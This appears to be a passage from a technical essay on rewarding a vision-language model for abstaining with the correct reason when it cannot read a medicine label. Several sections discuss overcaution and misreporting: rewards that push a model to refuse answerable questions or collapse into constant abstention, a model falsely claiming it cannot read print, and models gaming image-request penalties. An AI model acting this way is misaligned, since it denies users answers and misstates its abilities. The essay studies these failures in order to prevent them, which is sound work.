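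Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried the description test on 17 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna described the images without seeing the questions, and four weaker models used the descriptions to retry the questions they had failed. This fixed 43–48% of each model's failures on average. The researchers also gave the weaker model's own description to a stronger model to reason from, which fixed 33–43%.

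Both fixes worked on many of the same failures. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, each fix worked for 46% of Qwen3-VL-4B's failures, and the reported ratios imply that both worked for about 29%. Some of these successes were probably luck, since a failure counted as fixed if any of several attempts succeeded. But the overlap also means that a failure may have more than one cause, so a grader that accepts only one reason will sometimes mark down an answer that gives another valid reason.

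Testing a model with a written description can also make another fault look like a perceptual one. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count things in edited pictures, such as the legs of an animal with one leg too many. The model got 4.2% right from the pictures and 100% right from written descriptions, which suggests that it couldn't see the edits. But when asked to draw a box around each item, it drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the questions, so in roughly a quarter of cases it had found everything and still gave the wrong number.

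The equivalent for the medicine label is a model that can read "100 mg" but answers "50 mg" out of habit. The answer "I can't read the print" would be false here, so the developer should treat such photos as answerable.

### What an enlargement can and can't show

Enlargement is the main test for small print. In an early example from *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), cropping closer and closer to a small street sign gradually raised the probability of the right answer. But enlargement simultaneously removes the surroundings and spreads the same pixels over more tokens, and if the service had shrunk the photo, it may also restore detail that the model never received.

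Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They collected 2,753 questions that three open models got wrong from the whole image but right after the relevant region was enlarged. A question counted only if enlarging a random region of the same size didn't also work. When the first image had about a seventeenth of the original pixels, enlarging the relevant region of that shrunken image fixed 47–73% of the failures, compared with 1–3% for a random region. So the models had often received the detail but couldn't use it at that size.

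Text needed the original pixels more often than objects did. At the same level of shrinking, 27–35% of the text failures remained after the researchers tried every magnification of the shrunken version. The figure was 6–17% on V\*, a test of small objects in large photos. Enlarging shrunken text more than about four times per side didn't help, and going from 8 to 32 times lowered the success rate by 16–18 points. A developer should therefore crop from the original file. The answer "The print is too small for me" is true whether the model lacked pixels or tokens.

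When Ge and colleagues repeated the comparison with different random regions, 95% of the object labels and 99% of the text labels stayed the same. However, they told the models where to look. When the models had to guess from a heavily shrunken image, their guesses covered the right region for only 19–62% of the questions. This limits the test more outside training than in labelling, because a developer who photographs the packets knows where the dose is.

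Crops can mislead as well. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model correctly said that a street sign prohibited speeding, but changed its answer to "slow down" when it also received a crop of the sign. So one changed answer shouldn't decide a label. In *VisionThink* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question at full resolution and eight from a smaller copy of the image. They classed a question as needing full resolution only if the full-resolution image produced at least six more correct answers than the copy. They classed it as not needing full resolution if all sixteen answers were correct, and left out all other questions. The same rule would work for enlarged print, although it excludes the borderline photos, where the model's judgement matters most.

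### Asking people

People should see the photo as the user sent it and be able to zoom in. If they see only the shrunken copy that reaches the encoder, they may fail too, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the evidence is missing. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) shows how much image size can matter. Ten people read 300 images that each contained two layers of text, with two people per image. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read both layers in 96% of the images. At 64 by 64, they could still read one layer in nearly all of them, but never the other.

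Some text is readable to people but not to a model, even when enlarged. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) used distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that people read easily and models did not. A model that fails on such lettering has a perceptual limit, but it would be wrong to give "the print is too small" as the reason.

### Photos that don't give the answer away

Once the developer can label failures, they need photos that differ only in what the model can make out. For each packet, they take a sharp close photo, a sharp distant one and a close one that is out of focus. They ask the same question about each photo, then ask it again with no photo.

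The developer should ask about large print too, so that refusing every distant photo doesn't pay.

| Photo | Question about large print | Question about small print |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp and close | Answer | Answer |
| Sharp but distant | Answer | "The print is too small for me" |
| Out of focus | Answer | "The photo is too blurred" |
| None | "I received no photo" | "I received no photo" |

On half the packets, the brand name should be large and the dose small, and on the other half the reverse. Then questions about the dose will be answerable as often as questions about the brand name, and half the questions about distant photos will be answerable. The developer can check this by training one small classifier on the questions alone and another on the photos alone, the method He and Chen used to expose label leakage in earlier benchmarks. The photo classifier will still do well on sharp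 close photos and missing ones, where the question doesn't affect whether the model should answer.

A model may be able to tell distance from blur even when it can't read the dose, because the packet's edges are sharp in the distant photo and soft in the blurred one. The blur should come from the camera, because editing software may leave traces that a model learns to recognise.

An even stricter way to vary readability is to keep a label's pixels identical and change only the size of the photo around it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested current models on random five-character codes on plain backgrounds and measured the height of capital letters that a model could read half the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this was 4.2 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels in one 8,000 pixels wide, which the service shrinks before the model receives it. A developer could place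 the same label, with letters 8 pixels high, in a small photo and a very large one. A person could zoom in on either, but Sonnet would probably read only the label in the small photo.

These sizes are useful for planning photos but not for labelling them. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), models begin to struggle with text in real photos when it is about 20 pixels high, but can read clean digital text down to about 5. Vohra and Xu used their measurements to predict when a photo needed enlarging, assuming the important detail was 16 pixels high. For Claude and Gemini, the rule predicted that almost no photos needed enlarging, yet splitting photos into larger tiles raised accuracy by 11–14 points.

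### The rewards and the refusal threshold

The reward has four values:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 |
| Abstention with the right reason | +0.2 |
| Abstention with a wrong reason or none | −0.2 |

A claim that the model can't read the dose counts as a wrong reason whenever the model can read it. If there is no photo, any dose the model gives counts as a wrong answer.

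Let $c$ be the chance that the model names the right reason, $b$ the bonus for doing so and $d$ the penalty for a wrong reason. Abstaining then has an expected reward of

$$E = cb - (1-c)d$$

With $c = 0.9$ and both $b$ and $d$ at 0.2, this is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{1+E}{2}$$

which is 58%, instead of the 50% that applies when every abstention scores 0. A model that is 55% sure of the dose would now refuse, even though the harm from a wrong dose hasn't changed.

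The shift also depends on the reason for refusing, because the bonus makes refusal most attractive where the right reason is easiest to name. If a model nearly always recognises that a photo is missing, its threshold in those cases is close to 60%. If it names the right reason only 60% of the time when choosing between small print and blur, its threshold in those cases is 52%.

To keep the threshold at 50%, the developer has to make $E$ zero, which requires

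$$d = \frac{c}{1-c}\,b$$

For a model that is right about the reason 90% of the time, the penalty must be nine times the bonus. The table compares the original values with some that have this ratio.

| Right reason | Wrong reason | Difference | Threshold if 90% of reasons are right | Threshold if 60% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 58% | 52% |
| +0.02 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 50% | 47% |
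| +0.04 | −0.36 | 0.40 | 50% | 44% |
| +0.20 | −1.80 | 2.00 | 50% | 20% |

In the second row, the penalty stays small, but the model has half the incentive to find the right reason. The third row restores that incentive, but a model that is unsure of the reason will give a dose when it is only 45% confident. In the last row, a wrong reason is penalized more than an invented dose, so a model that detects it can't read the print may still score better by guessing.

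The third row seems the best compromise. The developer would have to measure $c$ and adjust the values as the model gets better at naming reasons, perhaps separately for each ground. Scoring a bare refusal at 0 would undo much of the benefit, because under the third row, stating a reason would then have a higher expected score than a bare refusal only when the model was more than 90% sure of the reason, and users would get fewer reasons.

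The mix of photos also affects the average reward for always answering. If the eight combinations in the photo table are equally common and there are four equally likely doses or brand names, a model that reads perfectly and guesses whenever it can't read averages +0.125 per question. This avoids one of the conditions under which Che and colleagues found that models collapse into constant abstention. If the model reads only 90% of the readable print correctly, the average falls to +0.025, so a weaker reader would need a larger share of readable photos.

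### Keeping a small bonus small in training

*VisionThink* shows that a small penalty can have a large effect. Its model first received a reduced image and could request the full one. When requests carried no penalty, the model learned to make one every time. When correct answers that had used the full image earned 0.1 less, it stopped making requests altogether, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the reduced image. *VisionThink* fixed this by comparing how many correct answers came from each version. If less than 20% came from the reduced image, the scheme penalised answering directly, and otherwise it penalised the request.

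GRPO creates a further problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the bonus, as it did with the penalty for wrong answers. If seven of eight refusals in a group give the right reason and one gives a wrong reason, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the two rewards differ by 0.4 points or by 2.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, met the same problem when they rewarded models for useful crops. They kept the outcome and the extra payment apart:

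$$A_i = \frac{O_i - \text{mean}(O)}{\text{std}(O)} + \big(P_i - \text{mean}(P)\big)$$

For the medicine label, $O$ would be +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and $P$ would be the score for the reason. A minimum standard deviation prevents division by zero. With the original reason scores of ±0.2, the refusal with the wrong reason in the group of eight now gets −0.35, and each refusal with the right reason gets +0.05. TIAR, which estimates the model's success rate from the same group, also adds its adjustment after the division. The division usually enlarges differences in outcome scores but not in reason scores, so the 58% threshold would move somewhat closer to 50%.

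Peng and colleagues' method also shows that a reward can use interventions during training. For each crop, they compared the model's score for the true answer without the crop, with it, and with random crops instead. They rewarded the crop only if the final answer was correct and the score with the real crop was higher than both alternatives by at least a small margin. Every other crop reduced the reward by 0.05, and the model could use at most six crops, so a correct answer always received a higher reward than a wrong one. On three tests of fine detail, this raised accuracy by 6.3 to 9.4 points over training that rewarded only the outcome. They didn't reward refusals, but the same comparison could check a sample of "too small" claims during training.

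### Relabelling as the model improves

A change in settings can make the label "too small" false without any change to the model's training. Earlier Claude models received images at most 1,568 pixels long, and newer ones accept up to 2,576. When Vohra and Xu applied each limit to the same 8,000-pixel image, the letter height that Claude Haiku 5.5 needed to read the text fell from 24.8 pixels to 14.4. Raising the limit would therefore make letters 18 pixels high go from mostly unreadable to mostly readable.

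Training also moves the boundary. In *Hawkeye*, training a 4-billion-parameter model to read illegible text raised the share of words it read correctly from 57% to 70%. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) measured how wide an object had to be for a model to find it half the time. Across 12 models, that width ranged from less than 0.3 image tokens to 1.28, and better models needed less. Doubling the number of tokens for a whole image makes each object at most 41% wider in tokens, so switching to a better model can make more labels out of date than giving each image more tokens does.

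The developer should repeat the tests after any change to the encoder, the image limits, the tools or the amount of reasoning, and at intervals during training. Testing 10,000 photos takes 240,000 responses, because the model answers eight times each from the full photo, the right crop and a random crop. The human readings don't need repeating, because a photo that people can't read stays unreadable however good the model becomes.

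Training can also show which labels need an earlier check. With four equally likely doses, a model that guesses will get at least six of eight attempts right about 0.4% of the time. If the model gets that many right on a photo marked "too small", it can probably read the print now. If it always refuses to answer about the photo, the developer has to force some answers to run this test.

An outdated label does limited harm under this reward because a correct answer still earns +1, unlike in the marked-question variant of *TruthRL*. If a model has become 95% accurate on the photo, its expected reward is 0.9 for answering and at most 0.2 for still saying "I cannot perceive that."

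### Results that would count against the scheme

The developer should test the trained model on new packets, with brand names and doses in combinations that it hasn't seen.

| Measurement | Result that would count against the scheme |
|---|---|
| How often the model says "too small" about distant and close photos of the same print | The two rates are similar |
| Accuracy of reasons, measured separately for each ground | The model can't distinguish small print from blur |
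| Enlarging the print after a "too small" refusal | It helps no more than enlarging a random region |
| Raising the image limit until the print becomes readable | The model still says "too small" |
| Forcing an answer after a refusal | The answer is right much more often than a blind guess |
| Ordinary questions about other images | Refusals become more common |

Separate accuracy figures are necessary because missing photos are easy to recognise. They account for half of the correct refusals in the photo table, so a model that identifies every missing photo and guesses at random between small print and blur is right 75% of the time.

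Raising the image limit is the most direct test of whether the model is tracking its own ability, because the photo and what a person can see in it stay the same. The model should start to answer if it recognises what it can now make out, but it will keep refusing if it has only memorised what "too small" photos look like.

A model that passes all these tests might have done as well with a simpler reward. The developer should train a second copy on the same photos, scoring every abstention 0, and have people use both copies to find the dose on real packets. Unless users of the first copy find the right dose in fewer photos, the extra labelling isn't worth its cost.
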